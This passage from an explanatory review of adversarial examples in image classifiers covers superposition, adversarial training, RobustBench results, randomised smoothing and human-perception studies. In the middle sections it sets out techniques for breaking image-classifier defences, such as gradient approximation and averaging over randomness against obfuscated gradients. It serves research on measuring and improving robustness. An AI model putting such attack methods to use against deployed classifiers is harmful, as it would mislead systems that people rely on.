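|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 20% | 12 |
| 50% | 54 |
| 70% | 560 |

People could probably still recognise many of the cats at 50%, and fewer at 70%. By this rough calculation, the human concept might have a participation ratio of dozens or even hundreds. That is still far below 3,060, so the contrast with ordinary classifiers holds. But the participation ratio alone gives weaker support for the claim that the most robust classifiers, at about 250, remain badly misaligned.

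The sampling method also affects the result. Random noise varies equally in every direction, so it has the highest possible participation ratio. If the classifier accepts the noise after only a slight change, the samples will still be almost pure noise, with a ratio near 3,072. A high dimension may therefore largely reflect the short distance from noise to the accepted set, in which case the two measurements are not independent evidence. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the distance measurements from natural photographs. These distances were slightly shorter and closely tracked those from noise, so the accepted set is close to natural photographs too.

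They also hold that robustness cannot be achieved without lowering the dimension. The correlation can't establish this, because adversarial training might cause both the robustness and the lower dimension. The claim isn't true by definition either. A classifier could in principle label every photograph correctly, along with every image within 8/255 of one, and confidently call everything else a cat. Its "cat" set would have nearly full dimension, but no small change to a photograph would fool it. Real networks may be unable to learn anything so contrived, but the example still shows that a classifier could pass every test that uses small perturbations and still classify static as a cat.

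The samples themselves are strong evidence, whatever their dimension. Nguyen's evolutionary search usually reached only low confidence with static on ImageNet. Salvatore and colleagues used gradients instead, and could start from almost any noise image and reach 80% or 90% confidence for nearly every class they tried.

### Several features on the same neurons

Superposition may explain why such combinations of tiny changes can alter a network's output. A network can represent a feature, such as fur or a wheel, as a direction in the space of its neurons' activations. In a layer with *n* neurons, only *n* directions can be at right angles to one another. In superposition, the network stores more than *n* features by letting their directions overlap slightly, which does little harm as long as only a few features are active at once.

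Suppose the direction for "fur" overlaps by 0.05 with the directions of 100 other features, and the network filters out any fur signal below 0.3. An ordinary picture of a truck might activate three of those features at full strength, which gives a false fur signal of 3 × 0.05 = 0.15. An attacker can activate all 100 at a tenth of full strength. The false signal is then 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5, and the network responds as if there were fur. The change looks like noise to a person because the 100 features have nothing to do with fur or with each other.

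Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. The rarer the features were in the training data, the more of them a network stored. Networks with more superposition were usually easier to attack, though vulnerability dipped where features shared neurons in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition. It also made the networks more robust than expected from the superposition that remained, so how the features overlap must matter as well as how many are stored.

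The evidence for real image classifiers is indirect, because nobody can list all the features of a large network or directly set how much superposition it has. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on versions of the classifier ResNet18. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild another network's activations from a few features at a time. The autoencoders rebuilt activations more accurately for the more robust versions. Less superposition in those versions could explain this, but so could other differences that make their activations easier to rebuild.

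*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) adds experiments with vision transformers, another kind of image network. It finds that the arrangement of overlapping features helps predict which attacks transfer and which classes are most vulnerable. It concludes that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but has not been shown to be necessary. Superposition is probably not necessary, because classifying Nakkiran's black and white images takes only one feature.

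### Which explanations fit together, and what would help

Most of these explanations are compatible. Nakkiran showed that useful patterns and plain errors occur in the same classifier. Superposition may be how a network stores the useful patterns, and Gorton and Lewis use it to explain the relabelled datasets. In their account, the perturbations contain small amounts of many features that are useful in ordinary photographs. A classifier can also have a very low error rate on photographs and still accept a vast number of other images, because photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible images.

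The explanations conflict only when someone claims that one of them covers every case. The relabelled datasets taught a network to recognise real deer, which could not have happened if adversarial examples were only random errors. But Nakkiran's attack would not have worked if they were all useful patterns. The explanations differ more in the remedies they imply.

| Cause | Would more photographs of the same kind help? | Remedy the explanation suggests |
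|---|---|---|
| Useful patterns that people don't see | No, they would confirm the patterns | Change the data or the training so that the patterns stop being useful |
| Rare errors in many dimensions | Yes, but the error rate has to fall steeply | Much more data, and a network suited to the task |
| Fitting wrong labels | Somewhat | Clean the labels or stop training earlier |
| Accepting too many images | Probably little | Train on images that are not photographs |
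| Superposition | Probably little | Use larger networks or store fewer features |

Robust classification could require a lot of data. Salvatore and colleagues cite a 2018 result for a simple mathematical model in which robust classification needs more examples than ordinary classification, by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of input values. By that rule, the factor would be about seven times larger for ImageNet images than for CIFAR-10 images. The result applies to one idealised kind of data, so it gives only a rough idea of how many more examples would be needed for photographs.

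If superposition causes adversarial examples, a network may have to store fewer features to become robust. It would then lose some of the information that made it accurate, unless its makers also made it larger. Giving up useful patterns can also reduce accuracy, because those patterns are real evidence about the label. Ilyas and colleagues note that robustness doesn't always require this loss, and describe a task where a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds one that is accurate but fragile.

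Their cleaned dataset shows that changing the data can work on real photographs. But they needed an already robust classifier to make the dataset, because the original labels don't indicate which patterns people care about.

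## Training classifiers to withstand small changes

The makers of a classifier can supply some of the information missing from the labels by assuming that a small enough change to a photograph never changes what it shows. Then if a photograph shows a cat, so does every image within the perturbation budget, and a training program can use those images as further examples of cats. Adversarial training relies on this assumption. It has made classifiers much harder to fool with small changes, but it has serious drawbacks, and the assumption is false for some images.

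### A minimum over weights of a maximum over changes

Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim of adversarial training as

minimise over θ: E[max over δ of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*)], with every value of δ between −ε and ε.

For the inner maximum, the attacker finds the permitted change δ that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the loss is calculated on the altered pictures. Suppose a network gives a photograph's correct label a probability of 95%. The loss is only 0.05, so ordinary training changes the weights very little. If an attacker can bring that probability down to 5%, the worst-case loss is 3.0, and adversarial training will change the weights to reduce it.

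The training program estimates the maximum with projected gradient descent. For the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used this loop:

1. Take a batch of labelled photographs and move each one to a random point within the budget of 8/255.
2. Hold the weights fixed and attack the current network with seven steps of size 2/255.
3. Compute the loss on the altered photographs with their original labels, and move the weights a little in the direction that lowers it.
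4. Repeat with the next batch, attacking the updated network.

A theorem by the mathematician John Danskin implies that, under certain conditions, the gradient at the worst-case input gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Real networks don't quite meet these conditions, but the loss on altered photographs still fell steadily.

Training worked only with a strong attack and a large network. When larger changes were allowed, networks trained against the single-step sign method learned to resist only that method, and projected gradient descent still fooled them. Some small networks that could learn to classify ordinary photographs assigned every picture to the same class when trained against the stronger attack. A boundary that keeps a whole region around each photograph on the correct side is more complicated than one that only separates the photographs.

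After this training, the CIFAR-10 network got 87.3% of unaltered test pictures right, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% under the single-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps and 45.8% under twenty. On MNIST's handwritten digits, accuracy stayed at 89.3% under the strongest attack with a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. It dropped sharply once the attacker could make slightly larger changes than those used in training.

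Training also takes much more computation, because every attack step needs its own gradient. According to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), each round of training with the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation.

### Defences that only blocked the attack

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a classifier still gets right under the strongest known attack that stays within the allowed amount of change. A stronger attack can only lower this share, so every measured figure is an upper estimate. The estimate can be far too high if a defence stops the attack program from finding adversarial examples that still exist.

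Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest of eight levels before passing the picture to the classifier. A tiny change usually leaves the rounded values the same, so the gradient is zero and the attacker can't use it to tell how to change the picture. But if the original values are evenly spread, a change of 8/255 can still move nearly half of them to another level. The attacker can compute the gradient without the rounding and use the resulting change against the full system.

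Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner named this problem in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways a defence can obfuscate gradients. It can make the gradient wrong or non-existent, as rounding does. It can add randomness, so that the gradient is different each time. Or it can run a network many times in succession, so that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. The 2018 paper gives attacks for all three. For example, an attacker can counter randomness by averaging the gradient over many random draws.

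Adversarial training has held up much better. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks published in 2020. Its entry for Mądry's method still has a robust accuracy of 44.04%, close to the original estimate. AutoAttack can also be too weak. One network from 2020 scored 18.50% under it but only 7.40% under attacks with more restarts.

### Progress on RobustBench

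The table shows each year's best new CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench as of April 2026. The budget is 8/255, and the robust accuracy is the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced.

| Year | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy | Extra training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | None |
| 2018 (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% | None |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% | Unlabelled photographs |
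| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% | Additional photographs |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% | Additional photographs |
| 2022 | 91.58% | 65.79% | Additional photographs |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 50 million synthetic images |
| 2024 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 300 million synthetic images |

Most of the gain came by 2020, and later gains came with very large numbers of generated pictures. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs.

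MeanSparse, an operation added to a finished network, suppresses small deviations of the network's features from their averages. Adding it to the 2024 network raised the score under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, but attacks adapted to the operation brought the score down to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without it. Adapted attacks also lowered the score on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where RobustBench lists a drop from 44.78% to 42.25%.

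This matters for ImageNet, where a MeanSparse network also has the highest score. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the network classifies 78.80% of unaltered pictures correctly, and 62.12% under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255. The second figure may be slightly too high for the same reason. Even so, the average accuracy of RobustBench's ImageNet models on unaltered pictures rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024.

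Bunzel mainly wanted to measure how much ordinary accuracy models lose when they are made robust, a loss that papers on robust classifiers rarely report. He compared each robust model with a normally trained model of the same or a similar design.

| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Average loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 points |
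| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 points |

Bunzel had to use a related design for more than half of the CIFAR models because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. The loss on CIFAR-100 falls to 14.0 points when only exact matches are counted. All the ImageNet comparisons use exact matches. Newer robust models lose less than older ones, but the ten most robust ImageNet models still average 13 points below the best ordinary classifier.

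RobustBench's newest entries date from 2024, but this doesn't show that progress has stopped, because researchers may have stopped submitting models. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports beating the previous ImageNet record by 11.4 points by training a giant network on a web-scale collection of pictures, which probably puts that network ahead of every model on the list. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) starts from the leading method, adversarial training on images from a diffusion model (a program that generates pictures by removing noise step by step). It also uses the diffusion model's internal representations as a training signal for the classifier. This improved both ordinary and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 tests used from zero to 50 million synthetic images.

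### A projected ceiling near 90%

More data and larger networks have helped so far, so perhaps enough of both would solve the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on synthetic datasets of different sizes and qualities, and fitted the loss with

*L* = *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ + *E*,

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but *E* remains. Poorer synthetic images raise both *B* and *E*.

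According to the formula, the previous record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A network with 79 million weights, trained with the same amount of computation, beat it by about one percentage point.

In the long-range forecast, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. This is hundreds of millions of times more computation than the record network needed, and a curve that fits well over the measured range could easily be wrong so far outside it. A better training method could also change the curve.

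To find out why perfect accuracy seemed unreachable, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 altered test pictures that still fooled their best network. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 labelled each one. The people got about 64% right on average, and GPT-4 got 44%. The people did clearly better on the unaltered versions, so the attack had changed what they saw. Assuming they would label all the remaining test pictures correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be about 90%, close to the projected ceiling.

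The team counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. The other 727 pictures no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of these, the network and most of the raters gave the same wrong answer. For example, a perturbation of at most 8/255 had turned a horse into something that people took for another animal.

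| | All attacked pictures | Without the 727 invalid ones |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Estimate for people | 90.46% | 96.46% |

So the benchmark's fixed labels are wrong for some attacked pictures, and a classifier that always agreed with people would lose points on them. But these pictures account for only 28% of the network's errors, and removing them still leaves a 17-point gap between the network and people. The raters were a few members of the team, and CIFAR-10 pictures are so small that people find some hard to recognise even before an attack. It is less clear how often the fixed labels are wrong for larger attacked photographs.

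### The multi-scale ensemble

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) tried to bring classifiers closer to human vision without adversarial training. People see an object from changing distances and with constantly moving eyes, whereas a classifier usually gets one sharp, still picture. Fort and Lakshminarayanan gave their network several copies of each picture at once, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, with random noise and small random shifts in position, contrast and colour.

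When an attack makes a network label a dog as a car, many of the earlier layers still contain mostly dog-like features. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also trained a separate classifier on each layer and combined the answers using a rule they call CrossMax. The rule adjusts the scores so that no layer or class dominates, then takes, for example, the third-highest score for each class. An attacker who pushes one layer's score for "car" very high gains nothing, because the rule ignores the top two scores. They aim for an "anti-Goodhart" ensemble, one that keeps working when somebody optimises against it.

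The network's reported robust accuracy under AutoAttack was about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. With some adversarial training added, the reported figures rose to about 78% and 51%, which would have been records. Attacks on the network also produced changes that people could interpret, such as cat-like shapes when the target was "cat". Fort and Lakshminarayanan hypothesised that a model whose adversarial examples can usually be interpreted this way will also be robust.

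Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that much of the defense's apparent robustness came from obfuscated gradients. They trained the network with the released code and attacked it with the same budget of 8/255, improving the attack one step at a time.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
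| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Same, computed on a copy that averages the layers' answers | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Same, with gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Same, with further adjustments | 11.3% | 13.8% |

None of these techniques was new. Zhang and colleagues used only 100 test pictures, so the last figures could be off by several points, but not by enough to make the original claims correct. They had no access to the versions with adversarial training, which may be more robust. Their result also counts against the hypothesis about interpretable changes, since this network produced many interpretable changes and was still easy to fool.

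The original version of the re-evaluation also had a serious error. It reported a robust accuracy near zero, but Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the attack had exceeded the budget. Each round started from the previous round's output and could add another 8/255, so twenty rounds could change a pixel value by 160/255. The figures in the table come from the corrected version. For a stronger version of the ensemble, Fort reports a preliminary robust accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100, which is less than half of the original claim.

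Fort also noticed that some successful attacks within the budget changed what people saw. He showed a lecture audience two of the altered images with a short list of possible labels. Most people called an altered picture of a house a road and an altered picture of the sea a mountain, as the network did. This wasn't a controlled experiment, since it used only two selected pictures and a short list of answers, but the result agrees with what Bartoldson and colleagues found.

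### Randomised smoothing

Attacks can show that a classifier is fragile but cannot prove that it is robust. Randomised smoothing gives a proof of robustness to a limited kind of change. It replaces a classifier with a smoothed one that adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. The noise for each colour value is drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

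Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move the picture without changing this answer. If the top class has probability *p*₁ under the noise and the runner-up has *p*₂, the answer stays the same within a radius of

*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal curve. The radius uses the norm from Szegedy's formula, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

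Suppose σ is 0.5 and the smoothed classifier gives "sandwich" a probability of 0.99 and "hot dog" 0.01. Then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326, so

*R* = 0.25 × 4.652 ≈ 1.16.

The proof works because moving a picture moves its whole cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily if the move is small compared with σ. Most of the copies that counted as sandwiches before must therefore still count as sandwiches. After a move of length *r*, the probability of "sandwich" is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − *r*/σ), and the runner-up's probability is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*₂) + *r*/σ).

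| Length of the move | Lowest possible probability of "sandwich" | Highest possible probability of "hot dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 9% |
| 1.0 | 63% | 37% |
| 1.16 | 50% | 50% |

Nobody can compute *p*₁ and *p*₂ exactly for a deep network, so a program estimates them from a sample of noisy copies, and the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. If the network classifies all of 1,000 copies as "sandwich", we can be 99.9% confident that *p*₁ is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23. With 100,000 copies the radius would be 1.91, so enlarging it this way takes a great deal of computation. Adding more noise gives a larger radius for the same probabilities, but it also makes the picture harder to classify.

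The guarantee covers every change within the radius, including those from attacks that nobody has invented yet. But a radius of 1.16 is small for a photograph with 150,528 colour values. Spread evenly, it allows each value to change by less than one of its 255 steps. Changing every value by 4/255, the usual limit for attacks on ImageNet, gives a total length of about 6.1, far outside the radius. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that smoothing with this kind of noise certifies only round regions, though researchers have developed variants for other shapes. Cohen and colleagues certified a correct answer within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of ImageNet test pictures.

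Other methods prove robustness under the max norm but greatly reduce accuracy. RobustBench lists a 2020 network with a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures is only 44.73%.

A certificate also doesn't show whether the answer is correct. If the smoothed classifier labels a patch of static a sandwich with a probability of 0.99, the same proof guarantees that it will keep doing so within the same radius. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an adversarial example by the radius around it in which the smoothed classifier provably keeps the wrong answer.

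### Ignoring changes that matter

A guarantee that a classifier's answer won't change is harmful where the answer ought to change. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with altered handwritten digits, for which a certified classifier kept its answer but people changed theirs. If two pictures differ by no more than the budget and people label them differently, a classifier that gives both the same label must be wrong about at least one of them.

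Adversarial training can teach this kind of error directly. If a training image of a house is within 8/255 of a picture people would call a road, the attack may find that picture, and the program will then train the network to call it a house. Bartoldson and colleagues saw preliminary signs that attacks during training produce such pictures. Allowing larger changes makes them more common, but allowing only smaller changes leaves more real adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues point out an extreme case: if changes can exceed 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn any picture plain grey, so no classifier could do well.

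No single budget suits every picture, because some pictures are closer than others to the point where people would change their answer. A budget that is safe for all of them has to be small enough for the closest one, so it gives little protection to the rest.

Tramèr and colleagues found that defences against small perturbations made classifiers less accurate on pictures whose meaning had changed. They trace the problem to features that predict the labels in a dataset but are too robust. Suppose every sandwich in a training set lies on a large blue plate, and nothing else does. The plate is too conspicuous for any permitted change to hide, so a classifier that detects only blue plates would pass every robustness test on similar pictures. If someone then removed a small sandwich from the plate, perhaps with a change small enough to be permitted, the classifier would still label the picture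 "sandwich".

Small changes can erase the bakery's faint ridges but not the plate, so adversarial training discourages a classifier from relying on the ridges but may encourage it to rely on the plate. The training also doesn't directly constrain how the classifier labels pictures that differ from the training pictures by more than the budget. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) argues that robust classifiers don't necessarily sort images as people do.

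## Whether robust classifiers and people draw the same boundaries

Comparing classifiers with people requires answers from both, but most research on adversarial perturbations assumes that the perturbations don't change people's answers. Some researchers have therefore shown altered pictures to people to find out whether changes that mislead classifiers also affect people. Others have made pictures on which two robust classifiers disagree and asked people to label them.

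### Altered pictures at a glance

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether images altered to fool neural networks also mislead people who see them only briefly. They altered photographs to fool ten networks at once, because such changes are more likely to also fool a viewer whose internal parameters are unknown. They also added a layer to each network that blurs the outer parts of a picture, as the eye does. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is easy to notice, but people with enough time generally still recognised the original object. The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing patterns, and chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog".

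Any noise might cause mistakes under these conditions, so Elsayed and colleagues also showed people pictures with the same changes added upside down. The flipped changes are just as large but have almost no effect on networks. Each person did up to three versions of the task, with cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage, which gives 91 comparisons. In 61 of them, the person was less accurate on the adversarial pictures than on those with flipped changes. In another condition, neither label was right. For example, people might see an aeroplane, altered so that networks would call it a dog, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the label the change was aimed at more than half the time, so the changes did more than make the pictures harder to recognise.

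Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, describe what is probably the same experiment, since the design and numbers of participants match. They report an increase in errors of 4 to 9 percentage points. Other participants, who had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, still had an error rate of 13.5% with adversarial changes and 8.9% with flipped versions of those changes. Some of the effect may therefore come from changes that cover parts of the animal.

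To test smaller changes, Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two altered copies of one picture side by side, again without a time limit. The picture might be of an omelette, with one copy altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". The researchers asked either which copy looked more like a cat or which looked more like a truck. The expected answer depended on the question, so always choosing the sharper copy wouldn't help.

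When no colour value changed by more than 2 steps, people gave the expected answer 52% of the time, and a network that had played no part in making the changes gave it 85.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. With 389 participants, the effect on people was statistically reliable, and it grew with larger changes. But it was tiny, and it appeared only because people had to choose which of two omelette pictures looked more like a cat. When people named single pictures, they made few errors even with changes of 16 steps.

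### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told people that a machine had labelled some strange pictures and asked them to guess the labels. Many of the pictures were fooling images from the evolutionary program of Nguyen and colleagues. In most of the experiments, between 80% and 98% of participants did better than chance.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, object that this measure exaggerates the agreement. With 48 labels to choose from, a participant who matched the machine on 2 of 48 pictures counted as better than chance, and a group choosing labels without seeing the pictures would have scored 45%. They calculated the average agreement instead.

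| Task | Average agreement with the machine | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling images: machine's label or a random one | 74% | 50% |
| Fooling images: machine's first or second choice | 62% | 50% |
| Fooling images: 48 labels | 10% | 2% |
| Static: choose the picture that fits a label, out of eight | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits: nine possible answers | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a small patch of noise: two labels | 73% | 50% |
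| Objects with an adversarial surface: two labels | 60% | 50% |

People agreed with the classifier more often than chance in every task, but when they had 48 labels to choose from, nobody agreed with it on as many as half the pictures. Agreement also depends on which wrong answers people are offered. One fooling image showed a glowing orange curve, which the classifier labelled "volcano" with over 99% confidence. Dujmović and colleagues gave people the choices "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can all have such a curve. Across ten pictures with wrong answers chosen this way, agreement was 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. With random wrong answers, it was 49.8%. People seem to have used the orange curve to rule out labels, but it wasn't enough for them to identify the picture as a volcano.

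Zhou and Firestone point out that people distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking that it is one. A classifier that must pick from a fixed list can't make this distinction. They also doubt that anyone could find the gibbon in the altered panda picture, so their results don't cover the smallest perturbations.

### Changes computed with a robust classifier

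These experiments mostly used changes computed from ordinary networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* that changes computed from adversarially trained networks affect people far more. They recruited 119 people online, showed each picture for 200 milliseconds and asked which of nine kinds of animal it showed. The changes had a total length of up to 30, measured with the same norm as in randomised smoothing. A change of length 30, spread evenly over the picture, shifts each colour value by about 20 of its 255 steps, five times the usual limit for attacks on ImageNet. The typical distance between two ImageNet photographs is much larger, at 130.

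With changes of this size, people no longer named the animal in the original photograph about 90% of the time. When Gaziv and colleagues aimed the changes at a particular animal, people named that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Changes of the same size generated using an ordinary network had no such effect, and neither did blending in part of a photograph of the target animal. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

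If a robust classifier and most people both label an altered picture of a dog as a cat, the picture isn't an adversarial example in the sense used here. It is closer to the altered house that a lecture audience took for a road. The experiment shows that robust classifiers and people are sensitive to many of the same changes, which is evidence for adversarial training. The match isn't exact, since changes had to be about twice as large to have the same effect on people as on another robust network. The nine buttons also didn't include "none of these", so some people may have chosen "cat" for a picture they wouldn't have accepted as one.

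More adversarial training didn't always bring the classifier closer to people. Networks trained with a budget of 3 produced more effective changes than those trained with a budget of 1, but raising the budget to 10 didn't improve the changes further and made them less disruptive for their size.

### Pictures that divide two classifiers

Altering a photograph tests a classifier only near that photograph, and somebody has to assume what the correct label is. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, avoid both restrictions by searching for pictures on which two classifiers disagree. In its simplest form, the score of a picture *x* is

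*c*(*x*) = min(*p*₁(*a* | *x*), *p*₂(*b* | *x*)),

where *p*₁ is the probability that one classifier gives to class *a*, and *p*₂ the probability that the other gives to class *b*. If the first classifier is 95% sure that a picture shows a 3 and the second is 90% sure that it shows a 7, the score is 0.90. People can't agree with both, so their answers always count against at least one classifier. An adversarial example is the special case in which a person takes the place of one of the classifiers.

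Golan and colleagues made pictures by starting from random noise and following the gradient of a version of this score. When both digit classifiers were ordinary ones, people usually couldn't recognise the pictures, even if one classifier had trained on many pictures that weren't digits. When an ordinary classifier and an adversarially trained one disagreed about a picture, people tended to agree with the robust one. When both classifiers were robust, the pictures were again often unrecognisable, so it is hard to say which one people agree with.

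Itay Reznik, Moshe Sipper, Raz Lapid and Tal Golan solved this problem in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* by searching only among pictures that an image generator can produce. They used four robust ImageNet classifiers, two of them convolutional networks and two transformers. All four had trained against changes of up to 4/255, and their robust accuracy ranged from 42% to 62%. The search worked like this:

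1. Choose two classifiers and assign each a different class, such as "lion" to one and "race car" to the other.
2. Draw 22 candidate inputs for BigGAN, a program that turns a list of numbers into a picture resembling one or more ImageNet classes.
3. Compute the probability that each classifier gives to its assigned class, and rank the pictures by the product of the two.
4. Move the search towards the best candidates and repeat, up to 500 times.

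The search uses no gradients, so obfuscated gradients can't affect it. Four classifiers form six pairs, and eight classes, from lions to garbage trucks, form 56 ordered pairs. For each combination of a classifier pair and a class pair, Reznik and colleagues ran the search at least eight times and kept the three pictures with the highest controversiality scores, which gave 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 pictures.

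Sixty people then judged 168 pictures each, so ten people judged each picture. They chose between the two classes that the search had used, with no time limit, and reported whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

| Source of the prediction | Agreement with individual people's choices |
|---|---|
| Each of the four classifiers, on pictures made to divide it from another | 48.6% to 51.3% |
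| Majority of the other nine people, on the same pictures | 85.0% to 86.8% |
| Each of the four classifiers, on pictures made with the other three | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 further robust classifiers, on all the pictures | 67.3% on average |
| Another person, on all the pictures | 81.3% on average |

Ambiguous pictures don't explain the low agreement in the first row. Even on pictures where all ten people gave the same answer, the four classifiers agreed with them only 45% to 55% of the time. When people were certain of their answers, the classifiers matched 48% to 53% of those answers, while the majority answer among other people matched about 93%. Reznik and colleagues also used a measure that takes confidence into account, on which 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. The two convolutional networks scored 0.10 and 0.15, both significantly above zero, but the transformers' scores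 were not significantly above zero.

### What agreement at chance means

The four classifiers' agreement with people had to average 50%, because two classifiers disagreed about every picture and a person who chose one of their two classes agreed with exactly one of them. Individual classifiers could still score above or below 50%. If one of them had drawn its boundaries where people do, people would have sided with it nearly every time. Reznik and colleagues checked this by simulating people whose choices followed one classifier's probabilities, with as much variation as real people show. That classifier agreed with the simulated people 85.5% to 87.9% of the time, and the other three would have averaged about 38%.

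The experiment shows that none of the four classifiers is clearly closer to people than the rest on the pictures they classify differently. It doesn't measure how often they disagree with people across all pictures. Four classifiers that matched people on almost every possible picture could still get 50% each if the search found the rare exceptions.

The results from the 17 additional classifiers are better evidence of a general gap, because nobody used those classifiers to make or select the pictures. Reznik and colleagues took them from the top of RobustBench's ImageNet list, after removing seven that were the same as two of the original four or closely related to them. The 17 classifiers agreed with people 14 percentage points less often than people agreed with one another. However, the pictures were chosen because robust classifiers disagree about them, so the gap is probably smaller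 on ordinary photographs.

The 17 classifiers agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with people. At least on pictures like these, each classifier seems to have its own boundary for what counts as a lion, rather than all of them sharing one that differs from people's.

A fairer comparison with the four targeted classifiers would use pictures aimed at one person. The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte has suggested that each person's visual system may have its own weak points, which experiments on groups would miss. One run of the search used on the classifiers evaluates up to 11,000 pictures, which would take a person about 18 hours at the participants' pace of about six seconds a picture. The search also needs a probability it can improve in tiny steps, and a person gives only an answer. We therefore don't know whether people would do as badly as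 the classifiers under the same kind of attack.

Agreement with people had no clear relation to a classifier's size, its ordinary accuracy or its accuracy under attack. With only 17 classifiers, a correlation would have to be about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could have missed a moderate relation. All the classifiers came from one benchmark with one kind of budget. They differed in training data and methods, so the experiment can't show what causes the differences between them. The results may also depend on the generator and the eight classes.

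The experiment is also limited because it offers only two labels. Someone who picks "lion" over "race car" may not think the picture shows a lion. The choices show where people and classifiers divide one class from another, but not which pictures they would exclude from both. A classifier could agree with people on every choice and still accept many pictures as lions that people would reject.

### Shared sensitivities and different boundaries

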